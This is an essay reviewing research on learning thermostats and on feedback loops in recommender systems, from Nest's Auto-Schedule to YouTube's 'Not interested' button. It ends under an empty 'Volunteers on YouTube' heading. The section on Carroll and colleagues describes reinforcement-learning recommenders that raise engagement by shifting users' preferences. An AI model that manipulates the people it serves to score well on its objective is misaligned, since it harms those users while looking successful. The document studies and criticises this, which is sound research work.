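*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes the two features that made the device "smart". Auto-Schedule builds a schedule from the temperature changes people make, producing a first version in about a week and revising it after that. Auto-Away switches the thermostat to an away temperature, which the owner can set, when a motion sensor in the wall unit detects no movement for about two hours. Owners can edit the schedule by hand and turn off either feature.

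The thermostat's user model is its schedule, although it describes a household rather than one person. Owners can read the schedule in an app, whereas drivers cannot see what a gearbox has learned. But the evidence behind the schedule is ambiguous, because someone who turns the dial explicitly requests a temperature for now and only implicitly indicates what they will want tomorrow.

Nest Labs had to decide how its thermostat should behave before it had learned a user's preferences. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes early trials in which the company gave users a ready-made schedule. They adjusted it so often that they wasted more energy than users who started with a blank one. Users also disliked temperatures they had never chosen. The company therefore began with an empty schedule, let it change quickly at first, and restricted it to temperatures that someone in the house had selected.

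Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* gives the rules for later models, up to the third generation. After about a week, the thermostat changes its schedule only when it detects at least two similar adjustments. Adjustments on two weekdays in a row change the schedule for every weekday, and adjustments on a Friday and the following Saturday change it for all seven days. Suppose a host turns the temperature down on Friday and Saturday evenings for a guest who likes a cooler house. Under these rules, those two adjustments are enough to make every evening cooler after the guest leaves.

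### A routine or an exception

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they did to the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The central finding was that the Nest could not distinguish routines from temporary changes that it should not learn.

A software designer in California was content with his Nest in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and because she disliked hot weather, the family lowered the temperature for her, probably by running more air conditioning. The thermostat learned the change. He complained that it had concluded "you're going to want to do this every day" and that he could not train it to assume anything else.

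Another participant had the opposite complaint, calling the thermostat "arrogant" because it would not hold an evening setting of 75°F (24°C) for even one night. Making the device learn more slowly would have helped the Californian but annoyed this user further, and any single rate of forgetting involves this trade-off. But changing the rate would not solve the whole problem, because a host with a guest and an owner whose taste has changed may turn the dial in exactly the same way for different reasons. Yang and Newman concede that the Nest did not use some helpful evidence, such as which members of the household were at home, but they argue that no set of sensors would completely remove the ambiguity.

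Nine participants said that the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that the learning did not work well. The paper incorrectly describes the nine as more than half of the participants. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or steady temperatures, so there were few exceptions for the thermostat to learn by mistake. The sample was unusual in that the main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households, and most participants were affluent and technically skilled. The researchers found some of them through their public posts about the Nest. People less interested in gadgets might have had more trouble correcting the thermostat, or might have made fewer adjustments.

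### Workarounds and proposed remedies

Several users changed their behaviour to suit the software. One adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. Months later, after he had deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, the thermostat stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* explains that the learning does not change manual edits. If the 2012 software worked the same way, his edits may have stopped the thermostat from updating the schedule.

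Auto-Away was just as hard to correct. A man working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F (27°C) because the thermostat had switched to its away setting. He turned Auto-Away off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case it was still on. A week later he found that the air conditioner had been cooling an empty house all day. He still left the feature off because he expected it to let the house overheat again while he was home.

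Yang and Newman propose three remedies. One, exception flagging, would let the thermostat learn from ordinary adjustments but let users mark any it should ignore. The Californian could have marked the changes he made for his daughter. But people do not always know at the time whether a change is temporary, and there is no obviously good moment to ask them later.

Incidental intelligibility means explaining the system in small pieces during normal use. For example, a thermostat could display "this will change all weekdays" when someone turns the dial. Most people won't study how a thermostat learns, but they may read one line while using it. Constrained engagement is a broader goal, which is that the device should ask for occasional, considered input, but little enough that a household with dozens of such devices could keep up.

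### When owners stop checking

A remedy that depends on the owner's attention works only if that attention lasts beyond the first few months. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after those households had installed the thermostat. Many had not looked at the schedule for over six months. One man said he had faith in the device because "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it."

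The interviewers asked participants to look at their current schedules and energy records. In four of the nine households, someone discovered that the thermostat was not doing what they thought. One man's air conditioner was cooling his empty house to 80°F on weekends, although he let it reach 85°F when he was out on weekdays. A woman was confident that the thermostat had learned what temperature she and her husband liked at each time of day. Her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule, even though its learning feature was on. These errors only wasted energy, but the owners would probably not have found them without the interview.

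This is a problem for the redesigned Auto-Schedule that Nest Labs released in November 2014. It also learned from the absence of adjustments, which the company took as a sign that users were satisfied with the temperature. Some users who make no adjustments are satisfied, but others are asleep, have stopped paying attention or have put on a sweater.

Nest Labs tested the redesign for six weeks. It told all participants that they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often (30.7 times against 33.3) and edited the schedule 31% less often (1.16 times against 1.69). The company reports neither the number of participants nor a test of statistical significance. Users could tell little about the learning. In the company's survey, 36% of those who had received the old version said they preferred the new one, compared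 with 46% of those who had really received it.

### Suggesting a schedule instead of imposing one

ThermoCoach, a research system, tracked when people were at home and emailed them suggested thermostat schedules. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a 12-week trial in summer 2014 in 36 homes with Nest thermostats. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and a third, of 13 homes, programmed it by hand and also received the suggestions. Each email showed the current schedule beside three alternatives, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a forecast of how much comfort the user would lose with each. The user could activate an alternative with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

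The homes that received suggestions saved 4.7% more energy than those with manual programming and 12.4% more than those with Nest's automation. Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 homes started with a constant temperature. The six that received suggestions all added setbacks, and none of the other nine did.

The trial does not isolate the effect of asking for approval. ThermoCoach also had better evidence, from Bluetooth tags and extra motion sensors. It was designed to save energy, while Auto-Schedule learned from adjustments that people mostly made for comfort. The sample was small and highly educated. In 25 of the 36 homes, someone had a master's degree or doctorate.

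The refusals are better evidence that requiring approval protects users. ThermoCoach had no information about pets or health. It suggested letting one home reach 87°F (31°C) during the day, and the owner declined because she kept rabbits. Another woman rejected warmer nights because she was already having hot flashes. A system that applied the same schedules automatically would have made both mistakes and corrected them only if someone objected.

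Users could approve a schedule without understanding it. A user called Liz in the study accepted a schedule with an 83°F setback. She repeatedly turned the thermostat down when she saw it set to 83°F, and didn't realise until the final interview that the schedule was the cause. She suggested that the system should notice repeated overrides and propose an alternative.

### Cold rooms, hot rooms and people who cannot reach the dial

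Most of these errors only waste money or cause discomfort, because a healthy adult who feels cold can change the setting. An infant can't, an ill person may not be able to, and an older person may not notice the danger in time. The marketing page *10 best ways to keep an eye on elderly parents at home*, from the thermostat maker ecobee, notes that older people's bodies are less able to detect and respond to extreme temperatures. It cites about 12,000 heat-related deaths a year in the US, more than 80% of them among people over 60. Those deaths have many causes, and the figure doesn't show that thermostats contributed to them.

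Away detection is riskier than a slightly wrong schedule because it can cut most of the heating or cooling while someone is home. Suppose that a house is equally likely to be empty or occupied on a weekday afternoon, and that a person at home has a 10% chance of not triggering the motion sensor for two hours. After two hours without movement, the probability that someone is home is 9%. Now suppose that at three in the morning the house is occupied on 95% of nights, and that sleepers have a 90% chance of not triggering the sensor for two hours. After two hours without movement, the probability that someone is home is 94%, but a rule that only counts hours without movement would treat this case the same as the afternoon.

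Even 9% may be too high. If turning down the heat in an occupied house is five times as bad as heating an empty one, the thermostat should switch to its away setting whenever the probability of occupancy is below one in six. If the person at home is a newborn and the error is a hundred times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1%. The right threshold therefore depends on who lives in the house, which a motion sensor does not reveal.

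Thermostats do sometimes switch to away mode by mistake at night. On Google's user forum, Djquinn31 (2023) described waking on two winter nights to find the house at 58°F (14°C) and the thermostat in away mode, with the reason listed in its history as "No Presence Detected". That is one person's account, but Engadget's *Nest devices get better at knowing when you're home* (2016) suggested that most owners had probably experienced false away modes. To address the problem, Nest added the location of the user's phone as evidence of whether they were home.

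Thermostats that use phones to tell whether anyone is home can also miss people who don't have the app. Lennox's *What if someone is home and I leave the house* (2026) explains that its thermostat sets the temperature back once every participating phone has left the area. Anyone still at home without the app has to turn the feature off at the thermostat. A visiting grandparent might not know to do this, and a baby can't. The heat pump company Quilt advertises radar that detects people who are completely still, which would keep a system from mistaking a sleeping household for an empty one if it works as described.

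A software bug, not a learning error, caused the best-known case of a Nest leaving a family cold. In January 2016 a New York Times writer, Nick Bilton, and his wife woke at 4 a.m. to a crying baby. According to his article, republished by NDTV as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, he had set the thermostat to 70°F (21°C), but the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C) and the device was off. The bug had drained its battery, so it could not keep the house at the right temperature. Fine Homebuilding (2016) traced the fault to an update from the previous month and pointed out the danger to older or ill people.

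There appears to be no documented injury or death from a wrongly learned schedule or a mistaken away mode. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators of a death from heat or cold might never examine the thermostat's history. Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* describes limits at which Nest thermostats start heating or cooling even when they are off. The heating limit is on by default, but the cooling limit is off by default in homes with central air conditioning. Google says the limits are meant to protect the pipes and the house, but a bedroom can be too cold for a newborn long before the pipes freeze.

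### What current models ask first

On Nest models up to the third generation, Auto-Schedule is on by default and changes the schedule without the owner's approval. For the fourth generation, Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings that owners can choose from. "Automatic" applies each change and sends a notification, "Suggestions" waits for the owner to accept or reject it, and "Off" makes no changes. The thermostat also displays a message when it is learning from an adjustment, which is close to what Yang and Newman meant by incidental intelligibility.

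Suggestions mode partly solves the problem with exception flagging, because the owner can decide after the visitor has left. But the owner still has to connect the suggestion with the visit. A sample notification in Google's welcome guide, in a copy from the distributor Sigler, reads "Update Comfort temp to 70?" with the explanation that the owner seems to like it a little warmer. It doesn't show which adjustments led to that inference. A host who saw "based on Friday and Saturday evening" would find the mistake more easily.

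Owners can also erase everything the fourth-generation model has learned, but they cannot undo the reset. Turning off learning leaves the existing schedule in place, according to Google's instructions, so an owner who does this after the thermostat has learned a visitor's temperatures will keep them until someone edits the schedule.

Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* describes a ten-day history of each switch between home and away, with some of the reasons. Owners of the 2011 and 2012 models no longer have this history because those devices lost their app connection, notifications and phone-based away detection on 25 October 2025, according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. The dial still works, but anyone who used the app to check that a parent's house was warm now has to check another way, such as by phone.

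## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that each person sees. Users mostly watch or skip what the system shows them, so the record of their behaviour reflects the system's earlier choices as well as their own tastes, and it gives little evidence about options the system hasn't shown. A system that learns from this record and then chooses again is in a feedback loop, in which its output shapes the behaviour it learns from.

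Recommender systems have far more implicit than explicit evidence of what users prefer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

### How a slight lean grows

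Suppose a feed shows a user 100 short videos a day on two topics, cooking and football. She likes the topics equally and finishes half of the videos she sees on each. By chance, the feed starts with 52 cooking videos and 48 football videos, so she finishes 26 and 24. To show more of what she seems to like, the software divides the next day's slots in proportion to the square of the number of videos she finished on each topic. The squares are 676 and 576, so cooking gets 54% of the slots on the second day.

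| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos, % | 52 | 54 | 58 | 65 | 78 | 93 | 99 |

Her taste has not changed. The software went wrong by counting the videos she finished without dividing by the number it had shown her. If it had divided, it would have found that she finished 50% of the videos it showed her on each topic. Real systems don't literally square their counts, but any rule that gives the leading topic more than its proportional share has the same effect. With strictly proportional shares, the lean would stay at 52% on average, but nothing would correct it.

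Dividing by the number shown works best early on. By the seventh day she sees about one football video, and whether she finishes it reveals very little. The software would need exploration, which means deliberately showing some items it does not expect to do best so that it can learn about them.

### Two failures that leave the same record

Now suppose the software divides correctly, but watching changes the user. Each cooking video she enjoys makes her a little more interested in cooking. She sees less football, loses track of the teams and stops caring. After some months the feed is again 99% cooking, but this time she really would skip football videos if they were shown to her.

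The two records look almost identical, but in the first case the software's estimate has become less accurate, while in the second the user's preferences have shifted toward it. A test batch of football videos would distinguish them, because the unchanged user would finish half of it and the changed user would skip it. For the changed user, though, the test would only confirm the estimate, so a company that judged its recommender by how accurately it predicts would count her as a success.

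The test also can't show whether the feed caused the change. She might have lost interest in football anyway, and a good user model should reflect that. To tell whether it did, the company would need to know what she would have wanted if she had seen a different feed.

### Interest that feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models mathematically how a user's interests can grow more and more extreme. It represents the user's interest in each item as a number, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. The number can change each time the system shows her the item and she clicks or ignores it.

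The distance a user's interests have moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each interest since the start. Her interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it. No real person has infinite interest in anything, but the paper notes that its results also extend to a bounded scale.

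The conditions for degeneracy are mild. If the system keeps showing an item, weak degeneracy requires only that a user's interest in it always has a chance of rising when it is above some level and of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change has a limited size and that interest far from the middle moves further out by at least a fixed amount on average.

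In the simplest version, each showing of an item multiplies the user's interest in it by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 10.8 after 25 showings. If *k* is −0.1, perhaps because the user gets bored, it shrinks to 0.07. The recommender behaves the same way in both cases, so whether the loop runs away depends on the user. The recommender controls how fast interest changes by controlling how often the item appears.

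### Why accuracy can make it worse

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who clicks on an item half the time when her interest is zero and 73% of the time when it is one. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added the step to her interest in the item, and a refusal subtracted it. If the step is positive, each click raises her interest and makes another click more likely, but if it is negative, each click lowers her interest. The researchers state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under this rule only interest in items with positive steps is pushed steadily toward an extreme.

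Five recommenders each chose five of 100 items, 5,000 times in a row. The random one changed the user's interests most slowly. Two standard learning algorithms that include some exploration changed them faster, and a recommender with access to the user's exact current interests changed them faster still. The fastest was given how much showing each item would shift the user's interest in it, and chose the items with the largest shifts. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

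An oracle recommender, which knows a user's preferences perfectly, speeds up the feedback loop because it fills every slot with the items she already likes most. She clicks on them, her interest in them rises, and they stay at the top. A less accurate system shows her more items that she ignores, so her interest in her favourites has fewer chances to grow.

Enough random exploration slows the change in a user's interests by spreading recommendations over more items. But when the researchers added only a little noise to the oracle's rankings, the user's interests changed faster. Without noise, the oracle had stuck with whatever she happened to like at the start, while a little noise led it to other items in which her interest grew more quickly. Only larger amounts slowed the change. A designer who added a small amount of randomness as a safeguard could therefore make the problem worse.

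A larger fixed pool of items slowed the runaway growth of the user's interests under the random recommender and the two exploring algorithms, which had more items to try. It sped up that growth under both all-knowing recommenders, which had more items to choose from for which interest grew quickly. A pool that keeps growing offers better protection. If five new items arrive each time the system shows five, it never has to repeat an item. At that rate, the user's interests stopped running away under the random recommender and both exploring algorithms, but not under the two all-knowing ones.

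The model assumes that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another, so the protection from a growing pool depends on new topics. If watching one cooking video makes a user want to watch others, a thousand new cooking videos don't add a thousand separate interests. Video platforms receive new videos constantly, but new topics arrive much more slowly.

### Any item she mildly likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model in which items can resemble each other. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, whose directions might stand for genres or themes. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product of the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she consumes item *q*, her preferences *p* change by the rule

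*p*(new) = *p* + η × (affinity for *q*) × *q*, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her preferences turn toward it. If she dislikes it, they turn away.

If a user's affinity for an item starts at 0.5 and η is 0.1, her affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after 20. If it starts at −0.5, it falls to −0.97 after 20 showings, so she comes to strongly dislike the item.

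Under this rule, the system can please a user with almost no information about her, by finding one item she mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly. The total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit however long she uses the system. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender has learned its users' tastes, since it could also get high ratings by changing those tastes. Dean and Morgenstern also describe "mode collapse", in which everyone whose taste is near a popular item ends up with the same taste.

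They propose instead to recommend things people like while leaving their preferences about where they started. Always showing the item closest to a user's taste fails because her taste slowly shifts toward that item. A random mixture can do better. If her taste lies midway between two fairly similar items, showing each half the time makes their pulls roughly cancel out. This requires a suitable range of items and a user who becomes less impressionable over time. The system also has to know her original preferences, which it can learn only by showing her things that may change them.

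The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which would have the opposite effect.

### Predicting a shift before causing it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies should predict how a new algorithm would change users' preferences before they release it. Its main concern is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by making users' preferences easier to satisfy. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on training recommenders this way.

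A neural network learns to estimate each user's current preferences from records of what past users saw and chose. An assumed rule about how people choose then converts these preferences into a predicted choice. To test a new algorithm, the researchers let it select items for a simulated user. They then predict her choice, add it to her history and repeat the process. This forecasts her preferences under an algorithm that no real person has used.

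The paper then scores the algorithm's selections in three ways. The first score measures ordinary engagement. The second measures how much the user would have valued the same items with the preferences she had at the start. The third uses the preferences she would have developed if the feed had chosen items at random, which the paper calls "natural" preference shifts. The penalized system maximizes all three scores with equal weight.

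| Algorithm | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system produced the most engagement by pushing users into one narrow range of tastes. The content it showed them had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty removed most of that effect but reduced engagement by about 30%. The system that optimised only one step ahead also shifted users' tastes, though less, so avoiding long-term optimisation is only a partial remedy.

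These figures come from a simulated population whose preferences changed according to rules the researchers knew. The researchers also gave the system an incentive to shift users' tastes, by making users with certain tastes choose more predictably. When they used the trained network instead of the true rules to estimate scores, the penalized system still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the estimates understated the damage. Judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalized long-term system had an estimated score of 1.28 and a true score of −0.08. A company with real users would have no true score to check its estimates against.

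A recommender that penalizes changes in users' preferences has to decide which changes are legitimate. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and she comes to love it, a penalty based on her initial preferences treats this as damage. A system that followed that standard strictly would deliberately keep its user model out of date. Using a random feed as the baseline allows some change, but what that feed shows depends on the catalogue. If 90% of the videos are about football, "natural" change means the change that comes from watching mostly football.

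Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each user with a version of that user who could see and weigh everything available, but nobody can collect that data. They present their baselines as cautious substitutes that will flag some harmless changes in preferences. Such baselines are reasonable for deciding which changes to investigate, but less reasonable for deciding what people should be allowed to come to like.

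### More engagement, less value

A feed can fail its users even if their preferences never change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right.

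Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two systems. System 2 thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 reacts to whatever is in front of it. Each item has a probability *p* of triggering System 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. They call this quality "moreishness". After each item, there is a probability *q* that System 2 still wants more. While it does, an item is worth *v* on average, and the user gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

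A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, until System 2 has had enough. In the second, System 1 keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the second figure is negative, System 2 decides not to visit. Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

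| Moreishness (*p*) | Session length, in items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, engagement, which rises at every step until the user suddenly leaves for good. Engagement is highest when her visits have become worthless to her. The model offers an explanation for why some heavy users delete their accounts.

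The platform could also have lengthened the sessions by improving its content. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.9 to 0.93, the average session is again about 14 items, but it is worth 7.1 to the user instead of 1. The platform cannot tell these two changes apart from session lengths alone. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's general result that one pattern of behaviour can fit opposite accounts of what a person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues' host and platform both mean well, but they fail because they assume that people do what they want to do.

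Moreish content is not always bad. If a change that makes content more moreish also makes each item more valuable, engagement and value rise together for a while before diverging. The model's weakest assumption is that System 2's preferences are the ones that count. People sometimes enjoy an evening of trivial videos and feel guilty afterwards, and the guilt isn't obviously the better guide to what they want. Whether people come back could give a platform some evidence, since System 2 makes that decision. Other researchers have built a recommender that learns from return visits for this reason.

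### What people say they want from a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement differs from stated preference. They recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

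Readers preferred the algorithm's selection very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier. Overall, its selections made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but given these results, the extra time was a poor sign that people wanted what they were seeing.

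The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Following people's stated wishes can therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

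Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a larger gap by asking about values instead of individual posts. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. They compared these with the values the users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

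Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the study was repeated, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Users of both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did, so they would have had little reason to correct it.

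Replies may explain part of the gap. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replies to a post in anger could then get more posts like it and reply to those too. Epstein and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and have not tested it causally. The data on individual behaviour are also sparse, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

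### Evidence from longer periods

Both Twitter studies compare feeds at a single point in time, whereas a feedback loop involves change over time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of purchases and music listening, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It tested eight recommenders, retraining them each month on the simulated users' latest choices. In different runs, users took 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of their choices from the recommendations.

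The "paradox" is that, in some earlier research, recommendations made each person's consumption more varied but different people's consumption more alike. At the end of the two years, the simulations showed something similar. On Last.fm, users who followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, purchases became concentrated on fewer products. With one recommender, coffee purchases were 36% higher when users followed 80% of recommendations instead of 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

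Over time, however, each person's consumption became less varied. The paper concludes that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. The first conclusion is too strong, because users who followed more recommendations still ended with more varied listening than those who followed fewer. The second is doubtful, because variety declined along a similar path whatever share of recommendations people followed, even when they followed none. In addition, 40% of the options the simulated users considered on their own came from their most frequent past choices, which would narrow their consumption without any recommender.

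Barlacchi and colleagues list conflicting studies of real users. Some found that recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to, and others found that they broadened individual choices. According to Milli and colleagues, research on YouTube found that viewers often reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them. Many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist videos step by step.

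The most direct evidence against strong effects comes from a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues. According to Milli and colleagues, it found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

This result counts against the faster versions of the theory. In the example from Dean and Morgenstern's model, 20 showings were enough to turn mild liking into near-total devotion. Regular Facebook users see far more than 20 posts in three months, so the experiment should have found a large effect if political feelings changed that easily. The result does not rule out slower change, or effects on tastes in music or video. The experiment also could not detect a change that reached everyone, such as writers producing angrier posts because the algorithm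 rewards them.

### Users who hold back

One possible reason for the weak effects is that people return to their settled opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) includes this tendency in its model, which represents an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. After each click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the position of the article she just read. If she doesn't click, the average excludes the article.

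Suppose that a woman's opinion at each step is a weighted average of her original opinion (45%), her current opinion (45%) and the article she reads (10%). If she starts firmly against a proposed law (−1) and keeps clicking on articles in favour of it (+1), her opinion moves to −0.64 and stays there. If she stops clicking, half of the remaining shift disappears at each step. The weights limit how far her opinion can shift, whereas interest can grow without limit in Jiang and colleagues' model. These results come from different assumptions about whether anything pulls a person back, not from evidence about people. The null result on Facebook and Instagram fits better with the assumption that something does.

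In the model, a user can also protect her opinion by clicking less whenever it has moved too far. This keeps the long-run change within a limit she chooses, and she can still read some of what the platform offers. She loses some enjoyment, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her original view. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds friends who keep clicking and pass the recommendations' influence on to her. If both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own, her clicking eventually falls to zero.

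Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people report choosing strategically what to click on, so the idea has some basis in behaviour, but their evidence for how well it works consists of proofs and simulations. The strategy requires people to remember their original opinion and notice that they have moved away from it. That is a lot to expect, given that about half of the students in Basu and colleagues' driving study could not recognise their own driving. The strategy also makes preferences even harder to infer, because a user who avoids an article to protect her opinions leaves the same record as one who finds it dull.

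### A proposed loop with language models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models and their users form a similar loop. Developers train the models partly on what users say and prefer, and the models' answers then influence those users. The danger is double counting, as with the car in the motorway merge. Users take the model's answer as independent confirmation of their beliefs, although the model learned it partly from them, and their increased confidence is then treated as new evidence in the model's training.

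In one mathematical version of the feedback loop, a model exchanges beliefs with a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. The group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the number of people, the weight the model gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the model's. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The calculation leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the model gains independently of its users, both of which counteract the loop.

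Evidence of feedback loops from real use is suggestive at most. In records of conversations with GPT models, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. A new version might also attract different users or tasks, which would change the messages without a feedback loop.

A recommender can narrow each person's feed in a different direction, whereas a language model that learns from all its users together would tend to make them more alike. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing the model would not solve the problem, because it would replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

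## Telling a video feed what you do not want

Users can interrupt a feedback loop by correcting the feed's wrong guesses about their preferences. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram provide controls for this, from a "not interested" button to a full reset. One user can't easily judge whether these controls work, because her feed changes from day to day anyway and she never sees the feed she would have had without using them.

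Researchers get around this with sock-puppet audits, in which they compare scripted accounts that differ in one behavior. These audits measure what a button can do when someone uses it with perfect consistency, which real people rarely do. On YouTube, scripted accounts and human volunteers produced very different results.

### Scripted accounts on YouTube

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports an audit run in August 2022 with 140 accounts. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, atheist criticism of religion, the American political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%.

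Each account then repeated one action 40 times. Some looked for a homepage recommendation on the topic and marked it "Not interested". Others chose "Don't recommend channel", disliked videos, deleted videos from their watch history or watched neutral news. A control group only refreshed the page.

"Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. It also reduced recommendations from similar channels the account had never rejected. "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic remained, so the average reduction was only 49%. Only these two controls produced a statistically significant reduction in all four topics.

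These percentages come from small samples. Five accounts tested each control on each topic, for a total of 50 recommendations, so each video counts for two percentage points. For atheist videos, "Not interested" cut the share from 42% to 2%, or from 21 videos to one. That drop is too large to be luck, but the ranking of the controls with middling results is less certain.

None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers always collected these beside the same video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the current video affects the recommendations more than the user's earlier actions do. Someone who has cleared a topic from the homepage can therefore see it recommended again after opening one video about it.

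Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. After weighting the answers to match the US population of adult users, they estimated that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Only 6% were unaware of "Dislike", which was much less effective in the audit. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used the button to try to stop them. They rated its effectiveness at only 3.4 out of 5, although it removed 88% of unwanted recommendations in the audit.

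### Volunteers on YouTube

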